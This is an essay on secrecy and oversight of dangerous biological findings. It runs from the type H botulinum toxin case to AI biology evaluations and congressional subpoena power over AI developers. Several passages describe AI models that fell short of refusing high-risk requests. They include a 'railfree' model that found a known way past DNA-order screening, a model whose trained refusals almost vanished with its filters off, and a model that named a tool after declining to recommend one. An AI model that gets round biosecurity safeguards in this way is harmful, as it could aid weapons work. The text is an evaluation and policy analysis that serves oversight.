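In October 2013 scientists at the California Department of Public Health, led by Stephen Arnon, announced the first new type of botulinum toxin in more than 40 years. They had found it in a sample from a sick baby and called it type H. Botulinum toxin is the most poisonous substance known, and the team reported that available antitoxins did not neutralize this type. At Arnon's request, the *Journal of Infectious Diseases* published two papers on the toxin without its genetic sequence, which the journal normally required.

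The stated reason for withholding the sequence was that no antitoxin existed yet, but the secrecy made it harder for other laboratories to develop one or find out whether they already had one. NPR's *Who's Protecting Whom From Deadly Toxin* (2014) found that access to the bacterial strain was also delayed. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) asked for the strain in 2011 to test existing treatments and did not receive it until January 2014. Officials from the CDC, NIH and the Defense Department, among others, also asked for it at a meeting in May 2012. That September, an NIH official wrote to Arnon that he had run out of ways to engage with him and was ready to "declare defeat."

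These officials clearly needed the strain and belonged to agencies that routinely handle dangerous material. They could question the scientist who held it, but for more than two years they did not get the evidence they requested. An AI overseer could be in the same position if a developer discussed a finding but would not hand over the transcripts or the model that produced them.

Other scientists couldn't check the claim either. Andreas Rummel of Hannover Medical School suspected the toxin might be a hybrid of known types. He said even part of the sequence would have helped laboratories diagnose patients. Eric Johnson, who had studied botulinum toxin for 30 years at the University of Wisconsin, wrote to the journal that nobody could properly evaluate the discovery without the materials and data. The journal's editors replied that they had expected the authors to share with reputable scientists.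 One of the journal's reviewers had advised against publishing without the sequence and suggested waiting a year or two, then publishing everything once countermeasures existed.

The California department also told the media, wrongly, that federal agencies had asked it to withhold the sequence. It later admitted the error to NPR, and a CDC official who knew of the 2012 meeting said he understood that the meeting had produced no such recommendation. The claim was plausible because Arnon had consulted the government. Similarly, when a developer says it consulted officials before withholding a finding, the public learns little about what those officials advised unless they can say so themselves.

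Once the CDC had the strain, it found that the antitoxin in the national stockpile worked against it. NPR's *Worries About Unusual Botulinum Toxin Prove Unfounded* (2014) reported the result that December, less than a year after the strain arrived. The full study, by CDC and University of Wisconsin researchers including Johnson, appeared in June 2015. It showed that the antitoxin protected mice and nerve cells, and it identified the toxin as a hybrid of known types, as Rummel had suspected.

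Susan Maslanka, who led the study, told CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, that the California team had used an older military antitoxin that may have lost strength. She called this a guess. If she was right, the alarm came from an ordinary laboratory problem that another group could have caught early. The first team appears to have reported its results honestly.

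This is the clearest case of secrecy protecting a mistaken alarm. The mistake was to treat the toxin as untreatable, but the alarm had some basis. A later review, *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, notes that existing antitoxins neutralize this toxin much less efficiently than they do the standard types.

Paul Keim, a former chairman of the advisory board, thought that the California team had acted responsibly in spotting the risk, and that the journal had found a good way to warn the public while withholding the dangerous part. But he argued that other laboratories should have received the strain sooner, perhaps before publication, and that the team could have shared the sequence under confidentiality agreements. To stop researchers from using secrecy against academic rivals, he suggested giving such data to a third party with no stake in the work, or setting a date for its release.

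### A third party that holds the data

*Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, published in *Science* in October 2025, followed something close to Keim's arrangement. Wittmann, Horvitz and colleagues, a team led from Microsoft, used AI tools to redesign known harmful proteins on a computer and tested whether the software that DNA suppliers use to spot dangerous orders still recognized them. Some products missed many of the redesigned versions. Before publishing, the team told the suppliers and software makers privately and helped them prepare fixes. The fixes caught most, but not all, of the versions that seemed most likely to work. Nobody made the proteins, so the study did not show that the designs would have been harmful.

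The paper describes the weakness and the repair, but the most sensitive data and code went to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science, a nonprofit based in Geneva. Researchers who want them must say who they are, where they work and what they intend to do. Reviewers assess each request, and successful applicants sign an agreement on how they will use the material. The arrangement allows wider release if the data stop being dangerous.

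This answers most of the questions that Campbell raised about H5N1. An independent body holds the data and decides who may see it, and the journal accepted this arrangement. The arrangement also gives skeptics a way to check the paper, which Rummel and Johnson lacked in 2013. *A national framework for managing dual-use research of concern* recommends wider use of similar platforms, with several levels of access and a log of who has seen what.

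The arrangement suits AI findings in an obvious way, since the data came from AI tools and a company's researchers led the work. But the authors wanted qualified people to have the data, so nobody had to compel them to share it. A nonprofit of this kind can vet people who request a finding, but it can't obtain one that a developer wants to withhold. The specialists who get access may or may not tell the public what they conclude.

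### Who would use the information

Lewis and colleagues argue that the danger of a biological fact depends partly on who might use it, so these cases should not be treated as a simple contest between openness and secrecy. If the only plausible attackers are a few highly skilled groups, they probably already know an easily discovered fact or can work it out, so publishing it mostly helps defenders. If there are many unskilled attackers, even an easily discovered fact may be worth keeping secret, because many of them would never find it on their own.

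The paper also compares a dangerous project to a puzzle. A missing piece matters most when it is the hardest to find and attackers already have the others, especially if it also makes up for something else they lack, such as money or equipment. A piece that is harmless today can become dangerous when the technique it depends on gets cheaper.

Lewis and colleagues draw three suggestions from this. Scientists should try to foresee hazardous results before doing the work, ask how much a result would help well-meaning people and how much it would help attackers, and release it in whatever way puts attackers at the greatest disadvantage. Lewis and colleagues lean towards at least limited disclosure for type H, because the worst outcome they foresee is a new terror weapon that would be hard to use. They worry more about mousepox, because vaccine-resistant smallpox could threaten civilization. H5N1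 is harder, because secrecy hinders both people who would misuse the data and those preparing for a natural pandemic.

These suggestions are useful, but they don't include a way to weigh one consideration against another. The authors also advise treating uncertainty about a hazard as a reason for caution, which on its face would have favored the secrecy about type H. They answer that information that clarifies a hazard is itself very valuable. For type H, the cautious course would have been to keep the sequence out of public databases and send the strain to the CDC immediately.

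An AI overseer would also need to judge how much a transcript would help an attacker. A transcript in which a model explains textbook material may look alarming but give an attacker very little, while a short exchange about the one step where people usually fail could be much more dangerous. An overseer who can't tell these apart would have to accept the developer's view of which passages are dangerous.

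### How biological secrets differ from intelligence secrets

If the chemist at the invented Tarsk plant retires and moves safely abroad, the agency can publish much of what the chemist told it. A dangerous laboratory detail becomes safer to publish when people have a defense against it, regardless of where its discoverer lives. Food and Drug Administration (FDA) scientists published the type H sequence in December 2014, after learning that the CDC had found an antitoxin that worked, according to CIDRAP. A fixed release date, like those in the classification system, therefore fits biology poorly. A better rule would require someone to reconsider publication whenever a treatment appears, a safeguard improves or the necessary equipment gets cheaper.

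A biological secret also differs from an informant's name in that competent laboratories can often rediscover it by experiment. The two flu teams came to the same general conclusion by different routes. According to Keim, scientists eventually had to determine the type H sequence again because the first team had not shared it. A withheld AI transcript might be even easier to recreate. Anyone who got the same model to answer without its safeguards could produce something similar, and a rival developer's model might soon be able to do it too. Secrecy then gives the developer time to act, for example by repairing a filter or warning vaccine makers, and an overseer should ask how the developer is using that time.

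Publication is also irreversible, because nobody can withdraw a method that thousands of people have copied. Intelligence leaks can do permanent harm too, but an agency can sometimes limit the damage by moving an informant or changing a code. Control over a finding can be lost well before a journal publishes it. This began to happen with H5N1 when Fouchier described his work at a conference in Malta in September 2011, before the board gave its advice. Lewis and colleagues warn that a late, public argument over secrecy can make things worse, because attackers can learn from it which results experts fear.

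Publication cannot be undone, which is a good reason to withhold first and decide later. Judge Warren reasoned in much the same way when he stopped the *Progressive* article. But this reasoning holds only if delay does little harm and someone eventually corrects any mistake. While the CDC lacked the type H strain, nobody there could tell doctors whether the national stockpile would protect their patients. The mistake was corrected only after people outside the original team got the material. An AI developer that withholds a finding for good reasons may still be wrong about it, which is a reason to give an independent group early access.

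### A small and selective record

The advisory board reviewed only six manuscripts between 2005 and 2012, and it advised redaction only for the H5N1 research. According to the National Academies, some people take the small number as a sign that there is little problem, while others think dangerous work is going unnoticed. This is hard to settle because journals don't pool data on papers they reject or alter for security reasons. In a 2012 survey of 127 chief editors of life science journals, only 11 had any experience of biosecurity review, and none reported rejecting a paper on those grounds.

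The outcomes are also hard to interpret. These accounts contain no public evidence that anyone used the mousepox or H5N1 papers to make a weapon. That could mean publication was safe, the remaining steps were too difficult, or nobody capable tried. The type H case also doesn't show that most biological alarms are mistaken. It became famous partly because other laboratories eventually tested the claim and found it exaggerated. If the toxin had really resisted every antitoxin, the same secrecy might now look wise, although the CDC would still have needed the strain.

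Successful secrecy would leave almost no trace. Lewis and colleagues mention stories of researchers who got an alarming result and quietly threw away their virus stocks. If the stories are true, those results never reached a journal or an advisory board, and any count of how often scientists withhold results omits them.

The scientists in these cases also had strong reasons to publish, since their careers depended on it. Even Arnon, who guarded the sequence, wanted credit for the discovery and published two papers about it. A company, by contrast, can sell access to a model without publishing its most alarming test results. These disputes are therefore little help in estimating how often a developer would withhold a finding that it could safely release.

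## What tests of AI models reveal and what their reports withhold

Published AI tests give a more direct idea of how much a developer needs to withhold. A few groups have released their methods and results in enough detail for a reader to consider which parts of a finding would help an attacker.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of whether language models help beginners with hands-on virology. The researchers recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous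 requests.

For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked alone in four-hour sessions, in a fully equipped laboratory and with no technical instruction. Their five tasks were pipetting, growing human cells, assembling DNA, producing a virus and measuring RNA. Together these resemble the work of making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main outcome was how many people completed the cell, DNA and virus tasks. Four participants with language models did (5.2%), compared with five without (6.6%).

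Other results slightly favored the group with models. About 69% of the people with models grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of those without, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 smaller steps, and a larger share of the model group completed 21 of them. Pooling the tasks after the trial, they estimated that models made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models could therefore have reduced people's chances of success or more than doubled them.

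The trial is therefore weaker evidence of safety than its main result suggests. Hong and colleagues had planned for about 19% of people to finish without models and 40% with them. So few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of finishing. An attester who announced only that the models made "no significant difference" would be accurate but rather misleading.

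The paper gives the passing mark for every task, and the analysis code is public. The researchers had little to redact because they had dealt with most of the hazard when they designed the experiment. The virus was a standard laboratory carrier that doesn't cause disease, and the products of the separate tasks didn't fit together into anything dangerous. An advisory board of biosecurity, virology and national security experts weighed the risks of publication and approved it. One member represented the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that helped fund the trial.

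### SecureBio's tests of two OpenAI models

SecureBio tests models before release, mostly with its own benchmarks. It chooses its own methods and discloses any funding for the work. Its best-known benchmark, the Virology Capabilities Test, has 322 questions about practical laboratory work and deliberately excludes overtly hazardous material.

SecureBio's July 2026 *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that OpenAI's model outscored every human expert on all four of its knowledge benchmarks. On World-Class Biology, which covers knowledge only a handful of specialists have, the model scored 68%, about nine percentage points above GPT-5.5. It could also rebuild published biological AI tools from the papers describing them, recovering 82% of their original performance on average.

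The safeguards did less well. In a test after its limited release, the model answered 99% of safe prompts but refused only 66% of high-risk ones, while the best models refuse over 90%. SecureBio also tested whether a "railfree" version, which has no outside filters and no learned tendency to refuse, could get DNA orders past suppliers' screening software. It usually found a known way past one commercial system. The public summary reports this success and adds that the method would be inconvenient for an attacker, but doesn't describe the method.

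SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, published on 2 December 2026, found no clear jump in biological ability. The model scored about 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra and far above human experts, but did worse than its predecessor on some other tests. These scores leave out questions the model refused, so they measure what it knows more than what an ordinary user could get from it.

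The most important finding was a fault in the safeguards. OpenAI trains GPT-6.2 Astra to refuse dangerous requests and also runs separate filters that block them. With the filters off, the first version refused only 2.1% of requests on SecureBio's advanced screening test, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. SecureBio got access on 26 October and reported its preliminary findings four days later. OpenAI then supplied an updated version that refused every request, and it released the model on 17 November.

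Every version with the full production safeguards had always refused the task. The fault still mattered because, if someone got round the filters or OpenAI switched them off for a trusted customer, the model's own training would have offered almost no protection on this task. The published account gives the kind of fault, its size and how quickly OpenAI fixed it. Those details would be hard to turn into an attack now that the fault is fixed.

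### The industry's reporting tiers

Developers have some shared rules for deciding what to publish. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* draws on discussions with experts and reflects its member companies' early thinking. It sorts the contents of test reports by audience. One audience, "trusted networks", includes government agencies, selected researchers, other developers and important suppliers. Private information goes only to those who need it to protect against the model's risks, such as the developer and sometimes a government agency.

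| Usual audience | Item | What it covers | Marked as depending on the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Research question | What the test was meant to find out | No |
| Public | Scientific domain | The general field, such as virology | No |
| Public | High-level methods | Whether it was a benchmark, a red-team exercise or a trial | No |
| Public | Public benchmark methods | The full method, if the benchmark is already public | No |
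| Public | Participant profile | People's training in biology and experience with the model | No |
| Public | Models tested | The models' names | Yes |
| Public | Task examples | Sample tasks without hazardous content | Yes |
| Public | Analysis method | How the evaluators calculated their results | Yes |
| Public | Key findings | Overall scores, human comparisons and general risk level | Yes |
| Public | Public benchmark results | Full scores | No |
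| Public | Study limitations | Problems such as a small sample | No |
| Trusted networks | Full threat models | Detailed accounts of how an attack could happen | Yes |
| Trusted networks | In-depth methods | Detailed design, including sensitive or proprietary material | No |
| Trusted networks | Detailed analysis | What the results imply about possible harm | Yes |
| Trusted networks | Model enhancements | Tools or extra training that improved performance | Yes |
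| Private | Specific vulnerabilities | A particular way to exploit a particular model | Yes |
| Private | Training data | Data used to make the model better at a biology benchmark | No |
| Private | Private datasets | Unpublished test material | No |

An item can move to a different tier once the result is known. Developers would normally publish a key finding, but the Frontier Model Forum advises caution if the finding confirms a specific new threat or an exploitable weakness. A developer might also share a vulnerability more widely after fixing it, or after a set period such as 12 months.

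The developer decides when an exception applies, which is a problem for outsiders. The tiers also favor secrecy in cases of doubt, because information should spread only when there is high confidence that it will do no harm. An overseer could use the list to ask which items a company had moved and what result justified each move, which is easier than deciding whether a whole report is open enough.

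### Why claims of inability need more detail

The Frontier Model Forum also reports that some experts argue developers should publish more, in every category, when they claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability. If the model really can't do something, a record of its attempts should be less useful to an attacker. Outsiders also need the detail to judge whether the test would have found the capability. These experts think a company could publish little more than the overall risk level when a model does cross a danger threshold.

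This argument's weak point is that a model can lack one capability and have another. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 did not meet its threshold for novel weapons, but treats the model as able to help with known ones. Transcripts from the novel-weapons tests could therefore be dangerous even though they support a claim that the model lacks the capability tested. An attempt that nearly succeeded might also help someone using next year's model.

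For such a model, the most useful details are probably how many hours the testers spent, how skilled they were, which safeguards they had turned off, and what result would have changed the developer's mind. A reader needs these details to judge a failed attempt, and they contain very little biology.

### One uplift result, layer by layer

Suppose a developer gives 60 beginners a difficult laboratory task. Of the 30 who use its model, 12 succeed. Of the 30 who have only the internet, 4 succeed. The numbers are invented, but the complete record would have layers like these:

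| Layer | Invented content | Hazardous? |
|---|---|---|
| Conclusion | The model substantially helps beginners with a difficult laboratory task | Rarely |
| Effect size | 12 of 30 succeed with the model and 4 of 30 without it | Rarely, for the task as a whole |
| Design | Science students, six weeks, filters off, independent graders | Mostly not, except some ways of improving the model's performance |
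| Task identity | The organism, the step and the condition that beginners usually get wrong | Often |
| Transcripts | What people asked and what the model answered | Often, but not every line |

Developers already publish some alarming conclusions. For example, OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "High" for biological and chemical capabilities, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026).

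Publishing the effect size would make a conclusion like this much more informative at little risk. A company could say that its model tripled the success rate, since 40% is about three times 13%. If it also published the counts, readers could calculate that the 95% confidence interval for that ratio runs from about 1.1 to 8.3, so the true effect could be very small or very large. If the trial had been ten times larger with the same success rates, the interval would be about 2.2 to 4.1. Disclosing whether each group had 30 people or 300 would not reveal any biology.

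Effect sizes become more sensitive when the developer breaks them down by step, because readers can then see where the model helps most. Hong and colleagues could publish such a breakdown because their tasks were harmless.

The design layer also depends on the task. The Frontier Model Forum generally wants detailed methods for uplift studies to be kept private or shared only within trusted networks. Yet the trial it helped fund described its methods at length, and a board that included a Forum representative approved this. Many experts told the Forum that techniques for getting better performance from a model should be public, but it found too little agreement to recommend this. Reporting the hours spent on these techniques would be a reasonable compromise.

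Most of the dangerous information is in the task identity and the transcripts, but evaluators can still release parts of them. In April 2026 SecureBio tested early versions of GPT-5.5 and published a short excerpt with the dangerous goal and the correct answers replaced by descriptions in brackets. Without identifying the tool, the excerpt shows that the model declined to recommend one and then named a suitable one anyway, a problem that a refusal rate would not show.

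An overseer would need to read the unpublished layers to judge whether the published ones are fair. For example, the "difficult" task might be one that most attackers could skip, or the participants who succeeded might have ignored the model's advice. The overseer could explain either problem in public without naming the task.

### Harmless details that reports leave out

Developers' reports have some gaps that information hazards don't explain. After consulting 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) proposed a standard for reporting chemical and biological benchmarks in *STREAM (ChemBio)*. Its 28 criteria cover the threat a test relates to, how evaluators built and graded it, how they brought out the model's abilities, the scores, the human or other comparison, and how the developer interpreted the results. The standard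 assesses only the reporting, so a developer could score well by fully describing a bad test.

The standard allows some secrecy. It gives examples of real information hazards, such as detailed help with acquiring a weapon or completing a critical part of an attack. It also includes a sample test question with the pathogen, the trait and the protocol blacked out. A reader can still see what sort of answer the question requires, how long a good answer is, and that the question is roughly average in difficulty for the test.

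McCaslin and colleagues let a developer that has to omit something sensitive keep full credit if it shows the detail to an independent body and publishes that body's statement about it. The statement is a small version of the attestation proposed for a congressional committee, and a government institute such as CAISI could provide it.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Of the 23 criteria they counted, 16 were fully or partly met by at least one report for at least one test. The totals for individual tests were much lower. OpenAI met 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another, Anthropic met at most 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind met 5 of 19.

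None of the companies published an example question, a full account of how it had drawn out the model's abilities, or the results that would have changed its conclusion. There may be security or commercial reasons for some of this, but other omissions are hard to defend on security grounds:

- Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with earlier Gemini models but left out human scores, which other researchers had already published. When Reed and colleagues added them, the model beat the experts on three of six tests and was plausibly level with them on the rest. The virology comparison wasn't quite fair, since the humans had taken a harder version.
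- OpenAI used an easier, single-answer version of the Virology Capabilities Test, on which o3 and its predecessor o1 both scored 59%. On the version that SecureBio recommends, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. The easier test had hidden the improvement.
- Anthropic reported results from 33 private questions on biological weapons without giving even a redacted example, so readers couldn't tell whether the questions tested simple recall or planning.

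Epoch AI also found that readers of the Claude Opus 4 report couldn't tell whether the model could ever have reached Anthropic's threshold for serious concern. The threshold was five times the score of people using only the internet. They scored 25%, so the model would have needed 125%, but the report didn't give the maximum possible score, even though publishing it would not have helped an attacker.

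These examples are more than a year old, and Reed and colleagues thought that reports were becoming more detailed over time. Their scores also involved some judgment, and they looked only at benchmarks. But they had chosen companies that were unusually open for the time. In June 2025, Epoch AI knew of no published information on whether xAI, Mistral, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested for biological risk at all. Developers could remove some of the present distrust by publishing what is safe to publish, which would require no committee or security clearances.

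### When the conclusion itself is hazardous

Evaluators can usually separate a conclusion from the dangerous details behind it, but a specific new threat may be impossible to describe safely. If a model found that an unexpected change let a virus escape a vaccine, even one sentence naming the virus and the change could reveal too much. An overseer could safely say only that the model had produced a serious new idea.

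A weakness that hasn't been repaired calls for temporary secrecy. The cybersecurity field has more practice with this. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model discovered several previously unknown flaws in widely used software. Irregular told the parties concerned but gave the public only a general description, because some of the flaws might still be present in working systems. Even reporting, without details, that a named model's biological filter has an unrepaired weakness could prompt people to look for it.

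Other conclusions are dangerous mainly because they direct attention. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) describes such a case in a passage quoted in Turner's *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). OpenAI invited two leading pandemic scientists to see whether a railfree model would give them sensitive, non-public ideas in response to simple, open-ended prompts. The test took place in a secure setting, and nobody shared the details outside the testing group. OpenAI warned that publishing specific findings could draw attention to harmful biological insights.

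OpenAI did publish the experts' overall verdict that the model "struggles to combine known biological concepts" into creative or novel threats. Even here it could release a conclusion, partly because the conclusion was reassuring. If the scientists had found that the model was good at this, announcing it would have told attackers what to try. The passage Turner quotes omits how long the exercise lasted and what would have counted as a novel threat. Both details matter in judging whether the model lacks this ability, and publishing them wouldn't point anyone to a particular idea.

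### What the tests cannot show about real attackers

A benchmark measures whether a model can answer questions, but an attacker needs to make something work. Epoch AI argues that a poor score is fairly good evidence of low risk but a high score is ambiguous. The laboratory trial supports this. Hong and colleagues chose models that had done well on biology benchmarks, but the models often gave beginners wrong DNA sequences and materials, errors an expert might have noticed. Participants in both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single model, perhaps because it's easier to learn a manual skill by watching someone do it.

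A trial can also make an attack look easier than it is. The researchers supplied the laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work and let people do the tasks separately. An attacker would have to obtain equipment without being noticed and get every step to work in sequence. Epoch AI points out that this is less of an obstacle for someone who already works in a suitable laboratory.

Other features of the trial could make an attack look harder than it is. Participants had eight weeks, couldn't study the tasks at home and had nobody to help them. A determined group could spend years on the problem and share the work. Its members might also be much better at getting useful answers from a model than students with four hours of training.

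Trials with beginners provide very little evidence about experienced attackers. Three SecureBio scientists spent about 22 hours questioning early versions of GPT-5.5 and found that the models usually withheld practical instructions but discussed the underlying concepts. The scientists thought this would probably limit how much the models helped beginners. However, someone with laboratory experience might be able to use the conceptual advice to decide where to focus their work.

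Test results also go out of date quickly. OpenAI's o3, one of the models available in the trial, scored 44% on the Virology Capabilities Test, while the newer GPT-6.2 Astra scored about 61%. Hong and colleagues caution against treating their result as an estimate of the worst that frontier models could do. The newer score can't be used to estimate how much better beginners would now perform, because the trial found only a loose connection between benchmarks and laboratory work.

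None of these tests measures how many people want to make a biological weapon or which steps they are stuck on, so a tripled success rate on one step could raise the risk of an attack a great deal or hardly at all.

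## What Congress can compel from an agency and from a company

Congress has been forcing private parties to hand over business records for about a century, and an overseer could use that power to seek the unpublished parts of a biology test. The objection that the intelligence committees are a poor model because Congress can't compel private AI developers is therefore wrong as usually stated. The Senate can even sue a company's chief executive under a statute that it mostly can't use against an intelligence chief. Agencies differ from companies mainly in having to report before anyone asks.

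### What agencies must tell the committees

The National Security Act makes the President chiefly responsible for keeping the intelligence committees informed. The duty extends to significant activities that an agency expects to carry out but hasn't begun. A companion section gives a similar duty to the Director of National Intelligence and the head of every agency that does intelligence work. These officials must also report significant intelligence failures and hand over material that either committee requests for its work.

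The U.S. Congress required agency heads to inform the committees only "to the extent consistent with due regard" for protecting sensitive sources and methods. An agency could read this as permission to withhold its most sensitive information. But FindLaw's *General congressional oversight provisions* includes a provision that bars officials from using the act to justify withholding information on the ground that briefing the committees would be an unauthorized disclosure. Agencies therefore have some freedom over how they brief the committees on their most sensitive material, but only a weak argument for never doing so.

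Covert action, meaning secret operations to influence events abroad while hiding the American role, has narrower rules. The President must approve each operation in writing and normally tell both intelligence committees before it starts. In extraordinary circumstances the President may tell only a bipartisan group of eight, made up of the party leaders in each chamber and each party's senior member on each committee. The Congressional Research Service (2019) notes that both law and custom determine when a smaller group of members gets the notice. If the President gives no advance notice, the law still requires a report "in a timely fashion" with reasons for the delay.

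These sections set no penalty for an official who fails to report, so the committees rely on other kinds of pressure. Intelligence agencies may spend money only on activities that Congress has specifically authorized, and the Senate confirms the people who run them. In 1984 Barry Goldwater, who chaired the Senate committee, complained that the CIA had helped to mine Nicaragua's harbors without properly telling his members. The CIA's director, William Casey, apologized and signed an agreement to give fuller notice of covert action, without the committee going to court. An agency that needs next year's budget has a strong reason to repair a quarrel like this, but a developer with private investors has no equivalent reason.

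### What Congress can demand from a company

The leading case on Congress's power to investigate involved a private citizen. In 1924, a Senate committee investigating the Justice Department subpoenaed Mally Daugherty, an Ohio banker whose brother had been attorney general, for his testimony and his bank's records. When he refused to appear, the Senate ordered his arrest. In *McGrain v. Daugherty* (1927), the Supreme Court upheld the Senate's power to compel him. It reasoned that legislators need information to write laws, that requests often fail, and that "information which is volunteered is not always accurate or complete." The last point also applies to the information AI companies volunteer in system cards.

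According to Fisher, the power is limited to inquiries that Congress has authorized and that have a valid legislative purpose. The questions must be relevant to the issue under investigation, and the committee must explain their relevance to witnesses. Courts have made the purpose test fairly easy to pass. In *Eastland v. United States Servicemen's Fund* (1975), a Senate subcommittee had subpoenaed a bank for the records of an antiwar group. The Supreme Court refused to block the subpoena, declined to examine the members' motives, and said that an inquiry can be valid without a predictable result.

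A committee that wanted to attest to a developer's claims would still have to be a little careful. In *Watkins v. United States* (1957), which concerned a union organizer who refused to name former Communists, the Supreme Court wrote that Congress has no power "to expose for the sake of exposure." The Court said expressly that it was not addressing Congress's power to publicize corruption or maladministration in government agencies. The preface to the Congressional Research Service's oversight manual (2026) also emphasizes government administration, quoting Woodrow Wilson: "Quite as important as lawmaking is vigilant oversight of administration." A committee is overseeing administration when it tells the public that the CIA's evidence doesn't support its claim, but not, or at least not obviously, when it says the same about Anthropic's evidence.

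A committee can solve this by considering legislation. If members are weighing a bill on testing or incident reports, they have a clear reason to ask whether developers' current tests work. They could then publish their conclusion as part of the case for or against the bill. If a committee said it only wanted to grade a company's safety report and had no interest in legislating, it would give the company's lawyers a new argument against the inquiry.

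A person who defies a valid subpoena risks contempt of Congress. Garvey (2017), in *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas*, explains that Congress may use contempt to make someone comply, to punish them, or to remove an obstruction. There are three ways of enforcing a subpoena, and the Congressional Research Service's *Congress's Contempt Power and the Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* treats each separately:

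- **Inherent contempt.** A chamber can order its own officers to arrest the person. The Senate did this in 1934 to William MacCracken, a lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers from his office, and the Supreme Court upheld its power the next year. Neither chamber has jailed anyone this way since.
- **Criminal contempt.** A chamber can refer the case to federal prosecutors. Conviction carries up to a year in jail, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute.
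- **Civil enforcement.** A chamber or committee can ask a court to order compliance. Someone who then refuses is defying a judge.

Criminal contempt doesn't work well against an administration. In June 2024 the House held Attorney General Merrick Garland in contempt for withholding recordings over which President Biden had claimed executive privilege, and Garland's own department declined to prosecute him. A developer can't claim executive privilege, but the Justice Department would also decide whether to prosecute the developer's chief executive, so an administration that wanted to protect the company could decline to prosecute.

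### Trade secrets and dangerous content

Commercial confidentiality, probably a developer's first objection, is weaker before Congress than almost anywhere else. Fisher lists trade secrets among the arguments a witness may offer against a subpoena, but adds that legislative needs can override them. Covington's *When Congress Seeks Cos. Nonpublic Info From Regulators* (2022), a law firm's advice to companies, warns that "in many cases, even trade secrets are not immune" from congressional investigators. It describes a confidentiality rule that restricts what a regulator may disclose but exempts disclosure to either chamber or its committees.

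If a company gives its secrets to a regulator, Congress may therefore be able to get them from the regulator. Oil companies fought over this in *Exxon Corp. v. FTC* (1978), one of the cases Fisher cites. The appeals court presumed that committees would handle confidential material responsibly. For a committee seeking AI developers' secrets, the findings CAISI holds would be an obvious place to start.

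A committee could also subpoena contractors and outside reviewers. Many have signed confidentiality agreements with developers, but a private contract generally isn't a lawful reason to refuse Congress. The Fifth Amendment protects individual witnesses from having to incriminate themselves, but it does not protect a company's records. A person who knowingly lies about something important in a committee's investigation commits a federal crime, even when not under oath.

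No recognized privilege covers information hazards either. A developer could argue that a transcript was too dangerous to send to Congress, and a sensible committee would probably agree to read it under guard at the company's office, or with the critical step removed. But the developer would have no legal right to insist on these terms.

The developer may still worry that members who obtain a hazardous finding might release it, since the Constitution protects them from prosecution for what they say in Congress. The intelligence committees developed their publication rules partly in response to this problem, but an ordinary committee with a subpoena doesn't have to adopt them.

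### Why a company can be easier to compel than an agency

A 1978 law, 28 U.S.C. 1365, lets the Senate enforce its subpoenas in the federal district court in Washington. Co-Equal's *Civil Enforcement of Congressional Subpoenas* describes the law as covering subpoenas to private parties. The statute refers to "any natural person" and to entities acting under state authority, so a careful committee would address its subpoena to the developer's chief executive as well as the company.

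The law excludes subpoenas to federal executive officials acting in their official capacity, unless the official is objecting on personal grounds and not asserting a governmental privilege that the executive branch has authorized. The Senate could therefore use this law to sue the developer's chief executive for refusing to produce a biology test, but not the director of CAISI for refusing to produce the same test on the administration's instructions.

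The House has no equivalent statute. According to Co-Equal, the House maintains that the 1978 law gave the Senate an extra method without limiting the House's existing power to sue. The House has relied on other legal grounds in its lawsuits, including some against executive officials. Those cases have tended to move slowly and end in settlements, so the House's position is less secure than the Senate's.

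The Senate has forced an unwilling company to hand over internal records. In October 2015 its Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations subpoenaed Carl Ferrer, the chief executive of the classified-advertising site Backpage, for documents on how the company screened advertisements for sex trafficking. Ferrer refused, citing the First Amendment. In March 2016 the Senate voted 96 to 0 to go to court to enforce the subpoena, and that August a judge ordered him to comply. The subcommittee used the documents in a public report in January 2017. A company's internal records on how well its screening worked closely match what an AI overseer would want.

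Ten months passed between that subpoena and the court order. In 2026 OpenAI went from early versions of GPT-5.5 in April to the release of GPT-6.2 Astra in November. A developer that resisted as Ferrer did could still lose, but by then few people would be using the model in question. The documents might help the Senate understand how the company makes decisions, but they would arrive too late to affect that model's release.

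The executive branch can also contest a subpoena that a company is willing to obey. In 1976 a House subcommittee subpoenaed AT&T for FBI letters requesting help with wiretaps. AT&T was ready to comply, but the Justice Department sued to stop it on national security grounds. The appeals court avoided choosing between the two branches and pressed them to negotiate. The administration could raise a similar objection if an AI developer's files included test results that the government had classified. That objection would make the company as hard to compel as an agency.

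### What AI companies have told Congress so far

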